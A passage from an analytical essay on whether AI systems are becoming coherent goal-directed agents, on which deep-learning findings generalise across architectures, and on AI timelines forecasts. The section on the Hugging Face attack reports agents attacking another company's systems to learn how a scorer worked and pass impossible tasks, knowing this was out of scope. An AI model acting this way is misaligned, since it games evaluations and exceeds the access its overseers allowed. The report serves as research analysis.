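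This seems to conflict with Tak's finding that more reasoning makes models more consistent. But a model may reason for a long time because it is struggling, so unusually long reasoning can be a sign of inconsistency without causing it. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced variance. Both results suggest that models become more consistent when they can correct themselves.

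Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, had lower error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance rather than bias) on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Overall performance still improved, and bias on the hardest questions fell faster than variance.

The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at following a steady path to it. This is evidence against the idea that a network trained to imitate an optimiser will quickly become a reliable one, at least in a very simple setting.

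Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent and resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measured errors against correct answers, not against the models' own preferences. A perfect maximiser that didn't know the answer could guess differently each time without violating any axiom. They partly addressed this by letting the leading models report probabilities, so that a model could express the same uncertainty on every attempt.

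Their forecast also depends on developers choosing the right training objective. The researchers believe the objectives in their tasks were roughly right, but they worry that when the objective is wrong, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve.

### Using abilities to reach a goal

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

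$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, and the model's ability to measure blocks should let it reach 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

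The researchers estimated each ability by testing it separately. Models took several noisy measurements when their only task was to estimate a block's height, but every model took significantly fewer when measuring was the first step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then measured each block once.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to its estimated potential. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property. But goal-directedness was not closely related to ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide what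 to build.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's replies. They also tested only goals given in the instructions. A model that had learned to keep its answers short might have skipped measurements because it was also pursuing that goal.

A newer study of one language-model agent, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour. But the agent coped well with changes to a task that didn't alter its difficulty, and with tasks where it had to reach one goal in order to reach another.

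### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence of how agents pursue goals over a much longer period. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the OpenAI agents involved had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

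If METR is right, the agents carried out the attack to get information that would help them get a passing score. Hundreds of agents pursued this aim together over several days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long tasks make AI behave aimlessly. Their behaviour fits better with the warning from Hägele and colleagues about wrong objectives, because the agents were pursuing the score rather than the work it was supposed to measure.

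As with o1's retrieval of the hidden file, the agents' persistence on one task is weaker evidence that they were expected utility maximisers. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Explaining this afterwards by saying that they valued the group's success, or expected to benefit later, doesn't test whether they maximised expected utility.

METR also warns that its investigation was limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied only the small share that used a particular message board, so the behaviour it saw may not be typical.

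### What would count as growing coherence

There is fairly good evidence that models' stated preferences have become easier to describe with a utility function, at least when the form of the question stays the same. There is much less evidence that one function describes a model's choices across different questions and tasks. The evidence that models store such a function internally is weaker still, because none of these studies showed that the scores found by probes cause the model's choices.

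The convergence claim is the hardest to assess. The improvement that Mazeika and colleagues found runs only up to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer studies measure different things. A model could rank outcomes almost perfectly, work no harder for its favourites and make scattered mistakes on difficult problems, and none of these results would contradict the others. Further tests could still count clearly for or against convergence:

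| Measure | Evidence for growing coherence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Utilities fitted to one wording predict answers to very different wordings, and do so better in more capable models | The fit improves within each wording, but different wordings keep producing different utilities |
| Choices in tasks | The trade-offs a model makes in one task increasingly match those it makes in others | Models complete more tasks, but their trade-offs remain just as inconsistent |
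| Errors | Variance falls with capability on long, hard tasks, and the remaining errors increasingly serve the same goal | Variance on these tasks stays high even when models have time to check their work |

Tests of the trade-offs models make in tasks would bear most directly on the coherence argument, because they could reveal the avoidable losses it depends on. Suppose a purchasing agent pays $20 to make one delivery an hour faster, then accepts a $5 discount to make another an hour slower. If an hour matters equally for both deliveries, the agent has spent a net $15 and saved no time overall. Researchers could give the same orders to increasingly capable models and add up each model's losses, without relying on their stated preferences.

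## What follows from a system's being a neural network

Researchers could test the trade-offs made by any system that makes choices, so knowing that a system is a neural network helps only if it lets them predict or do something more. A few consequences hold for every trained network because they follow from training itself. Beyond those, researchers have to rely on measurements, and a pattern they have seen in only one architecture is a poor guide to a network that nobody has designed yet.

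### What training guarantees

Networks that do equally well in training can behave differently in new situations, as in the example of the cheese in the maze. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to differences in how the networks work out their answers. No experiment could rule the problem out, because many different functions fit any finite training set.

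But the same is true of other learned systems. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, could learn to judge loan applicants by postcode when the bank wanted it to judge them by income. Assuming that future AI will be *learned* is enough to predict this kind of failure, and is safer than assuming it will be a neural network.

Because neural networks are trained by gradient descent, a researcher can use the same gradient calculation to find which weights contribute most to a dangerous answer, though she won't know in advance what she will find there. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions, with some networks memorising their data and others generalising from it. It adds that the field has no concise theory that predicts such outcomes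 from the details of training.

### Skills in order of usefulness

The essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, which proposes neural networks as the middle ground between today's chatbots and ideal agents, relies on several findings that might hold for networks in general. One is an explanation of scaling laws. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggested that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or the skill of continuing a numbered list. They made three conjectures:

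1. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which quanta it has learned.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks get further down the same list.
3. The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law. The quantum in position *k* on the list is useful with a probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

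If a missing quantum always adds the same error to the predictions that need it, a network that has learned the first *n* quanta has an average error of

$$L_n \approx L_\infty + C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain after learning every quantum and *C* is a constant. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in the Pythia family of language models. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, this exponent is *α*. The 1,000th quantum is then useful about 1,800 times less often than the first. Learning ten times as many quanta removes only 17% of the avoidable error, and removing half of it takes about 4,200 times as many.

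The model also explains how sudden progress on individual skills can produce smooth progress overall. In one test, small networks had to learn 500 tasks, each of which was to tell whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even sum. The error on each task fell abruptly, but at different times for different tasks, so the average error fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same weights. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, and group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this was only a rough check. Most predictions improved gradually as models grew, which could mean each one needs many quanta, or that quanta don't exist.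 Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption.

Later work supports the idea of a common order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed four families of language models through training on 91 simple tasks. The models, which had 410 million to 13 billion weights, reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in similar orders. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. But the evidence covers only transformers, and the agreement was much weaker when the researchers measured each model against its own best score.

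*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to derive a scaling law in which a model's size and its supply of unique text jointly limit how many skills it can learn. Training on the same text again adds no new rare skills. This derivation makes the quantization model useful, but other theories can also produce power laws. Power laws also depend on the data. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) describes models trained on data from quantum physics. Their error followed a stable power law near a critical point of the physical system, and the paper concludes that architecture alone does not determine whether such a law appears. A future network that learns mostly from its own experience might therefore not follow the curves that researchers have fitted to models trained on text.

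### Lottery tickets and simplicity

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained small image-recognition networks, removed the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. The reduced networks often had 10–20% of the original weights or fewer, but matched the original accuracy with no more training than the original networks needed. They did far worse when given new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large network contains a small one, a "winning ticket", that happens to have good starting values.

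Within about a year of that result, Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues found that resetting the weights to their original values failed in deeper networks, but resetting them to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training worked. This suggests that early training determines much of what a network can become. The experiments measured accuracy, though, so they don't show when a network's goals become fixed.

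Networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers that first learned which words often follow each other, then longer phrases, then structures such as nested brackets. This bias helps networks generalise, but it can also lead them to rely on shortcuts. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to give the right label. The networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to chance, even though the photographs still matched the labels.

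A neural network's simplicity bias depends on its components. Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that untrained networks tend to compute simple functions when they contain certain common components, such as units that turn negative totals into zero. Networks with other components can tend towards complex functions instead. So a planner can expect simplicity bias from the kinds of network that developers now build, but not from every possible network.

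### When a simple mistake beats the right answer

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more exact account of the preference for simplicity. It deals mainly with Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as data comes in. For a large number of examples *n*, a solution becomes more probable as this cost gets lower:

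$$\text{cost} \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

Here *ℓ* is the solution's average error on the data, and *λ* measures its complexity. Roughly, *λ* is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well.

Suppose a company trains a network to approve valid expense claims. The company wants it to check the receipts, but a simpler rule, "approve anything under $100", gets most of the training examples right. The simpler rule's average error is 0.01 higher than the intended rule's, and its *λ* is 10 lower.

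| Training examples | Extra cost of the simple rule's errors | Extra cost of the intended rule's complexity | More probable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | Intended |

Learning favours the wrong rule over the intended one until there are about 9,100 examples, even though the data is correct and the intended rule fits it better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that human values may be so complex that learning could favour a simpler and dangerous alternative in the same way.

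The theory covers a wide class of learning systems, including neural networks of many designs, so it is the kind of law a planner would want. Its weakness is that developers train networks with gradient descent, which doesn't necessarily find the most probable solution. Researchers have found the theory a useful guide to how real networks develop, but most of its theorems don't apply to them directly.

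### Transfer between architectures

State-space models such as Mamba and recurrent networks such as RWKV use a fixed-size memory instead of standard attention, so they are a good test of whether findings about transformers apply more widely.

Findings about the course of learning seem to transfer well between architectures. In 2025 James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen compared transformers, Mamba and RWKV at many points in training and found that they went through similar phases, with predictions that first reflected how common each word was and later how common longer and longer phrases were.

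Some interpretability tools also transfer between architectures. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose applied three tools developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, and most of them worked. One steers a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity, one reads its developing prediction from the middle layers, and one is meant to recover the right answer from a model trained to give wrong ones.

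Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared the internal features of a transformer and a Mamba model and found that most features in one had a similar counterpart in the other. Both models also had a similar mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because the two words appeared together earlier. But Mamba stored information about each token one position later than a researcher would expect from a transformer, so a monitoring tool that checked the usual position could miss it.

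There is also some evidence that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that more capable language models organised their representations more like those of vision models. But the similarity score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this meant strong agreement, with the rest being noise, or major differences.

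Other comparisons found clear limits. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on the same algebra problems. The networks all used methods from one family, but which methods each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Samy Jelassi and colleagues showed in 2024 that models with a fixed-size memory are much worse than transformers at copying long texts. Copying was the first skill to appear in the transformers that Liu and colleagues studied, so the order in which they saw skills appear may not hold for a different design.

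| How widely the finding holds | Findings |
|---|---|
| All networks trained by gradient descent, by construction | Training may produce something other than what the developer intended; she can calculate how each weight affects the error |
| Several architectures, by measurement | Simple patterns in text come before complex ones; similar features appear inside different networks; some tools for reading and steering networks still work |
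| One architecture or a limited range of sizes | The order in which language models acquire particular skills; the exponent of 0.083; winning tickets that start from their original values; the position where a model stores a piece of information |

The findings about several architectures come from models much smaller than the leading ones. Most of these models also learned to predict similar human text, so they may resemble each other because of the text rather than because they are neural networks. If so, the findings might also apply to other kinds of systems trained on such text, but might not apply to neural networks trained on something else.

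### From quanta to a sudden jump

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* uses the quantization model to argue against one version of the sharp left turn, in which a network suddenly acquires a "simple core of intelligence" late in training. The argument goes like this:

1. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
2. A simple core of intelligence would consist of only a few quanta, so a network could learn it quickly.
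3. It would also be useful for a great many predictions.
4. A network would therefore learn it early, and later training would add only rarer skills.

Suppose a network has to see 10,000 examples that use a skill or fact before learning it. A general planning skill that helps with one token in 1,000 would appear after 10 million tokens, while an obscure fact that helps with one token in a billion would take 10 trillion. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the network would learn to plan in the first millionth of the run, when it was still very weak and developers could study it safely.

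This conclusion is reassuring, but it ignores how hard the skill is to learn. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, keep the idea of quanta and add difficulty to it. In their version, the time a network needs to acquire a quantum is

$$T \propto \frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where *p* is the share of examples that need the quantum and *κ* is how hard it is to learn, given what the network already knows. They give the example of calculating $x^8$. Learning this directly may be very hard, but a network that has learned to square numbers can do it by squaring three times.

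Now suppose that planning is a million times harder to learn without some rarer skill, so that it would take 10 trillion tokens instead of 10 million. If the network acquires the rarer skill after 9 trillion tokens, *κ* falls and the network can learn planning after just 10 million more. A general and very useful ability then appears late and suddenly, even though the network still learns in quanta.

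Minniti and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale. On one logic puzzle, their network's error stopped falling about halfway, when it had learned only one of the two parts it needed. The error fell sharply when the network learned the other part, which it also needed for other puzzles. They tested the theory only on such puzzles and on a small transformer that turned numerals into English words, so nobody knows whether large language models contain bottlenecks of this kind. But Liu and colleagues found that 54 of 76 combined tasks appeared no earlier than the simpler tasks they were built from, and only 3 appeared before both of their parts, which at least suggests that prerequisites matter.

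The argument also depends on the important skill being useful for the *current* training objective. Planning a project over several weeks may hardly help a model predict the next word, but it becomes very useful when developers start rewarding completed projects. Minniti and colleagues changed which puzzles a network learned first just by varying how often each kind appeared. Switching from text prediction to reinforcement learning changes the mix of useful skills much more, so it could cause a jump in ability even after trillions of tokens without one.

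Even the link between how often a task appears and how long a network takes to learn it depends on the details of training. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rarer puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, because progress on it sped up once the network had learned the common one. In a simplified mathematical model, the extra time needed for the rarer task depended on the optimiser.

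Two other accounts of learning differ on whether to expect sudden jumps. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task. Developers who watched only test scores would see a late jump. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If that is right, the quantization model is wrong about how networks learn, but sudden jumps are less likely anyway.

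The argument is therefore good evidence against a late jump only for a skill that is easy from the start and useful throughout training. It also doesn't cover improvements made outside the weights. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games, without further training, when the surrounding software let it keep its reasoning.

### Can a neural network be anything?

A critic can object that calling a system a "neural network" rules out almost nothing. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved that a network with one layer of enough units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs.

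A small example shows why this is plausible. Let *r*(*x*) equal *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise, which is a common choice for a network's units. Then

$$r(x) - 2r(x-1) + r(x-2)$$

is zero up to *x* = 0, rises to 1 at *x* = 1, falls back to zero at *x* = 2 and stays there. Its graph is a tent, and a network can follow any continuous curve closely by adding up enough tents of different heights and widths. In principle, some setting of the weights could therefore make a network behave like an honest assistant, a schemer or a close imitation of an expected utility maximiser.

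The usual reply is that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The network with two weights could have ended up with 4 and 0, but gradient descent from zero always produced 2 and 2. The assumption is therefore informative mostly because of the training method, starting values and components that developers normally use.

This reply works, but it relies on a narrower assumption. "A network trained by gradient descent from common components" is less likely to be true than "a neural network", because it excludes emulated brains, networks with weights set by hand and networks that learn by local updates as brains do. Someone who defends the wide assumption as robust can't also rely on all the findings that depend on the narrow one.

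### Differences that matter more than the network

Steven Byrnes accepts that future AGI will be a form of machine learning, but argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that differences within machine learning matter hugely for alignment. He is most concerned with where a system's behaviour comes from. In its first stage of training, an LLM that encounters "a" as the next letter in a text becomes more likely to write "a" itself. People don't learn from observation this way. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but she will join the queue only if she wants some.

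LLMs learn from human writing, so they pick up the ordinary decency in much of it along with everything else. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn about people as an observer would, but to get its motives from a reward function that programmers write. He thinks that unless they find a way to write kindness into that function, the AGI will treat people as obstacles or tools, and any niceness will be an act. He also worries that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is pushing LLMs in the same direction, because it rewards success by any means.

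An LLM and Byrnes's brain-like AGI could both be neural networks, yet he gives opposite answers about whether each is likely to be friendly by default. If he is right, a researcher can infer very little about a system's motives from its being a neural network. She would still know that its goals depended on its training, and she might be able to read its internal activity. The tools for doing so worked on Mamba, but Mamba had learned from human text in much the same way as a transformer. Nobody can yet test the tools on the kind of AGI that Byrnes expects.

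Thane Ruthenis went further in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), arguing that fears about AGI concern systems that can plot in private to get what they want, as humans can. If LLMs can't do this, in his view, that shows only that they aren't AGI. He compared studying LLMs to learn about AGI with studying gorillas' brains to win a debate about moral philosophy with a human. He worried that researchers would conclude that LLMs are safe, then make a small change that removes one of their limitations without noticing that the limitation had made them safe.

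One commenter replied that AI no smarter than people could still transform the world, for example by automating research. Such a system might have to write out its reasoning in order to plan, and people could read what it wrote. The commenter put the chance of this at about 15% for AI that can automate research and development, and another commenter thought it much more likely. Ruthenis admitted that his title may have been too strong, but still held that the algorithms inside current models may not capture how an AGI would think.

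He predicted that LLMs scaled up a thousandfold with the same training set-up would not develop agency. Developers have since changed the set-up by adding far more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's agents have worked together to attack another company's systems to learn how a test was scored. This fits his warning that a change in method could remove a reassuring limitation. But those agents run on neural networks that researchers can study, so his claim of "nearly no data" is much harder to defend than it was in 2023. Even a general theory of how networks learn could have missed this behaviour if researchers had tested the theory only on models that did not yet show it.

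### A theorem about capable agents

Theories of agents can also be informative without assuming either neural networks or expected utility. In 2025 Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and two colleagues proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also showed how to recover that model from the agent's choices alone.

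Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when pushed, and a researcher wants to find out what it knows. She gives it a goal that involves pushing the door 10 times, and makes it choose beforehand whether it will succeed if the door opens more than 6 times or if it opens 6 times or fewer. The robot chooses "more than 6". When she changes the dividing line to 7, it chooses "7 or fewer". If the robot is good at achieving its goals, it must be treating the door as one that opens about 70% of the time. More pushes would give a more precise figure.

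The theorem applies even if the agent is imperfect, has incomplete preferences or lacks a single utility function for everything it does. The better the agent is at achieving goals, and the more steps those goals have, the more accurate its model must be. But the proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Because the researcher supplies the goals, it doesn't show what the agent would want if left to itself.

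The theorem is a counterexample to the view that "future systems will be agents of some kind" is too weak an assumption to be useful, although it applies only to highly competent agents. It is more general than any of the measurements on neural networks, and it applies equally to a hybrid or a brain emulation. But it can't locate the model inside the system, and knowing about neural networks helps with that. If the robot tells the researcher that the door opens 30% of the time while its choices imply 70%, the theorem gives her a reason to distrust its report. To find out whether the robot is mistaken or lying, she would need to look for the two figures in the network's internal activity.

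## How short timelines and automated research change the choice

How useful these findings will be depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues that future systems are increasingly likely to be neural networks, "especially in the short-timelines worlds where current research is the most valuable". If transformative AI comes soon, there is little time for another method to replace neural networks, which supports the assumption that advanced AI will use them. Work done now may also matter more in that case, so researchers may want to concentrate on it, but this doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold.

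### How long a method is likely to last

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quantifies the probability claim using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. LLMs date from 2017, so he expects an equally revolutionary advance in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning from 2010, so he expects an advance as revolutionary as that in about 16 years.

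The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a method's lifetime. A method of age *T* will last at least *t* more years if the part of its life that has already passed is no more than *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the whole. On that assumption, the probability of this is the same fraction:

$$P(\text{lasts at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The chance of a comparable advance reaches 25% after *T*/3 years. That is three years for LLMs and about five for deep learning, which are the figures Alexander gives. Neural networks are about 70 years old, so the rule gives these chances of lasting:

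| Method | Age | 1 more year | 5 more years | 24 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 9 | 90% | 64% | 27% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 94% | 76% | 40% |
| Neural networks | about 70 | 99% | 93% | 74% |

All three assumptions are safer if AI comes soon, partly because an unknown alternative to neural networks is less likely, but the difference between them also shrinks. Over 24 years, "it will be a neural network" is 47 percentage points safer than "it will be an LLM". Over one year, it is only 9 points safer, and assuming an LLM lets a researcher prove and measure much more. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for assuming only a neural network rather than an LLM.

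The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on the start dates. Counting from the deep convolutional networks of 1989 makes deep learning 37 years old and raises its 24-year figure from 40% to 61%. The start date matters even more for neural networks. For much of the 70 years that neural networks have existed, most AI researchers worked on other approaches. Counting from about 2012, when networks became the leading approach, lowers their 24-year figure from 74% to 37%.

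The figures are also too low because Alexander is forecasting the next advance of comparable importance, which doesn't have to replace what came before. The transformer, for example, was a huge advance within deep learning. If half of such advances would displace deep learning, a 60% chance of one within 24 years would leave deep learning with a 70% chance of surviving, not 40%.

The rule also ignores that an early arrival would be evidence about the method, since AI might come soon *because* somebody finds a better one. Suppose there is a 24% chance that something replaces deep learning within five years. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving in those five years if deep learning is replaced, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The new method then accounts for 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 of the total probability, and deep learning for 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.152. If transformative AI arrives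 within five years, there is a 39% chance that it uses the new method.

Alexander takes this possibility seriously. He wanted to persuade people who think AGI needs a new paradigm that AGI could still come soon. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computing power to scale a new invention quickly. He also thinks they won't risk pursuing one while more computing power keeps improving LLMs.

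### Forecasts made in 2026

How likely AI is to arrive early through a new method depends on why people expect it to arrive early. The best-known early forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

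In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a very different forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

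*Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post on the reaction to the new evidence, reports that Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030. The post puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2016 gave prosaic AGI a chance of more than 10%, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later forecast. Using deliberately conservative assumptions, it has a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. But it dates from February, so it doesn't account for the evidence behind the November forecasts.

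Under Alexander's rule, if advanced AI is forecast for 2027, even the assumption that it will be an LLM has about a 90% chance of being right. For late 2032, six years away, the figures are 60% for LLMs, 73% for deep learning and 92% for neural networks. Someone who expected AI only around 2050 would use the figures in the table's last column and have good reason to prefer the broadest assumption.

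Under the AI Futures forecasts, an early arrival is also less likely to come from a surprise method. Their simplest extrapolations continue trends in today's systems and put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so AI comes soon in those scenarios because neural networks keep improving. But this argument is partly circular, because the forecasts assume that networks can reach transformative AI and so aren't independent evidence for it. Someone who thinks networks will stall would usually reject the early date as well.

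### Giving more weight to early scenarios

In 2016 Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years (by late 2031) as if it arrived later. He based this on diminishing returns. If AI takes longer, many more people will have worked on the problem, so one more hour today will add less.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 chance that transformative AI comes soon. If it does, she gives a probability of 0.95 to its being a neural network, and if it comes later she gives 0.7. Her overall probability is

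$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.775$$

If she counts early scenarios ten times as heavily, the average becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.7}{10 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.90$$

She should still put the probability that future advanced AI will be neural networks at 0.775. The 0.90 is the share of her work's importance that lies in futures where AI is a neural network. It can help her choose a research topic, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

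The weight of ten is also only a guess. A weight of three would give an average of 0.84. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that early scenarios don't always deserve extra weight. They are more neglected and probably carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but if AI takes longer, people have more time to understand the problem and to gather money and researchers. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow roughly two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

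Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. In its two sets of rough estimates, a future without a takeover is 29% or 54% more valuable if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On the higher estimate, a researcher would do as much good by cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario as by cutting it by 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario.

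Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that condition, but funders should probably aim closer to 2035. It tentatively favours even later scenarios for work on making the future better if there is no takeover. Forethought describes many of the note's numbers as guesses and says that estimates made on another day could reverse the order. Still, the note shows that a single multiplier can't apply to every kind of work.

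The weighting argument also doesn't clearly favour the science of deep learning. A general theory of how networks learn might take many years. Forethought points out that slow strategies suit long timelines, while plans that use existing techniques suit short ones. If transformative AI comes in 2027, testing the models that companies are about to release may be worth more than looking for laws that hold for every network. A researcher who applies a tenfold weight consistently could end up with the trial and error that the neural-network assumption was supposed to improve on.

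That work wouldn't necessarily be wasted if the early forecast turned out wrong. A comment on *broad timelines* claims that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on long ones, more so than work aimed at long timelines does on short ones. This is plausible for testing methods and for training new researchers. It is less plausible for a monitoring tool that relies on a model's written reasoning, because a later network might not write any. *Quickly, There's No Time* is more cautious, advising against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and also against plans with no fallback if AI takes longer.

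### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The main new evidence behind the November forecasts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They looked at Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

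METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues reached the same figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

The estimate depends heavily on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account, reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another newsletter post, says that someone looking only at released models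 could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed about some points. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, which also weakens a forecast that moved by about three years largely because of this report.

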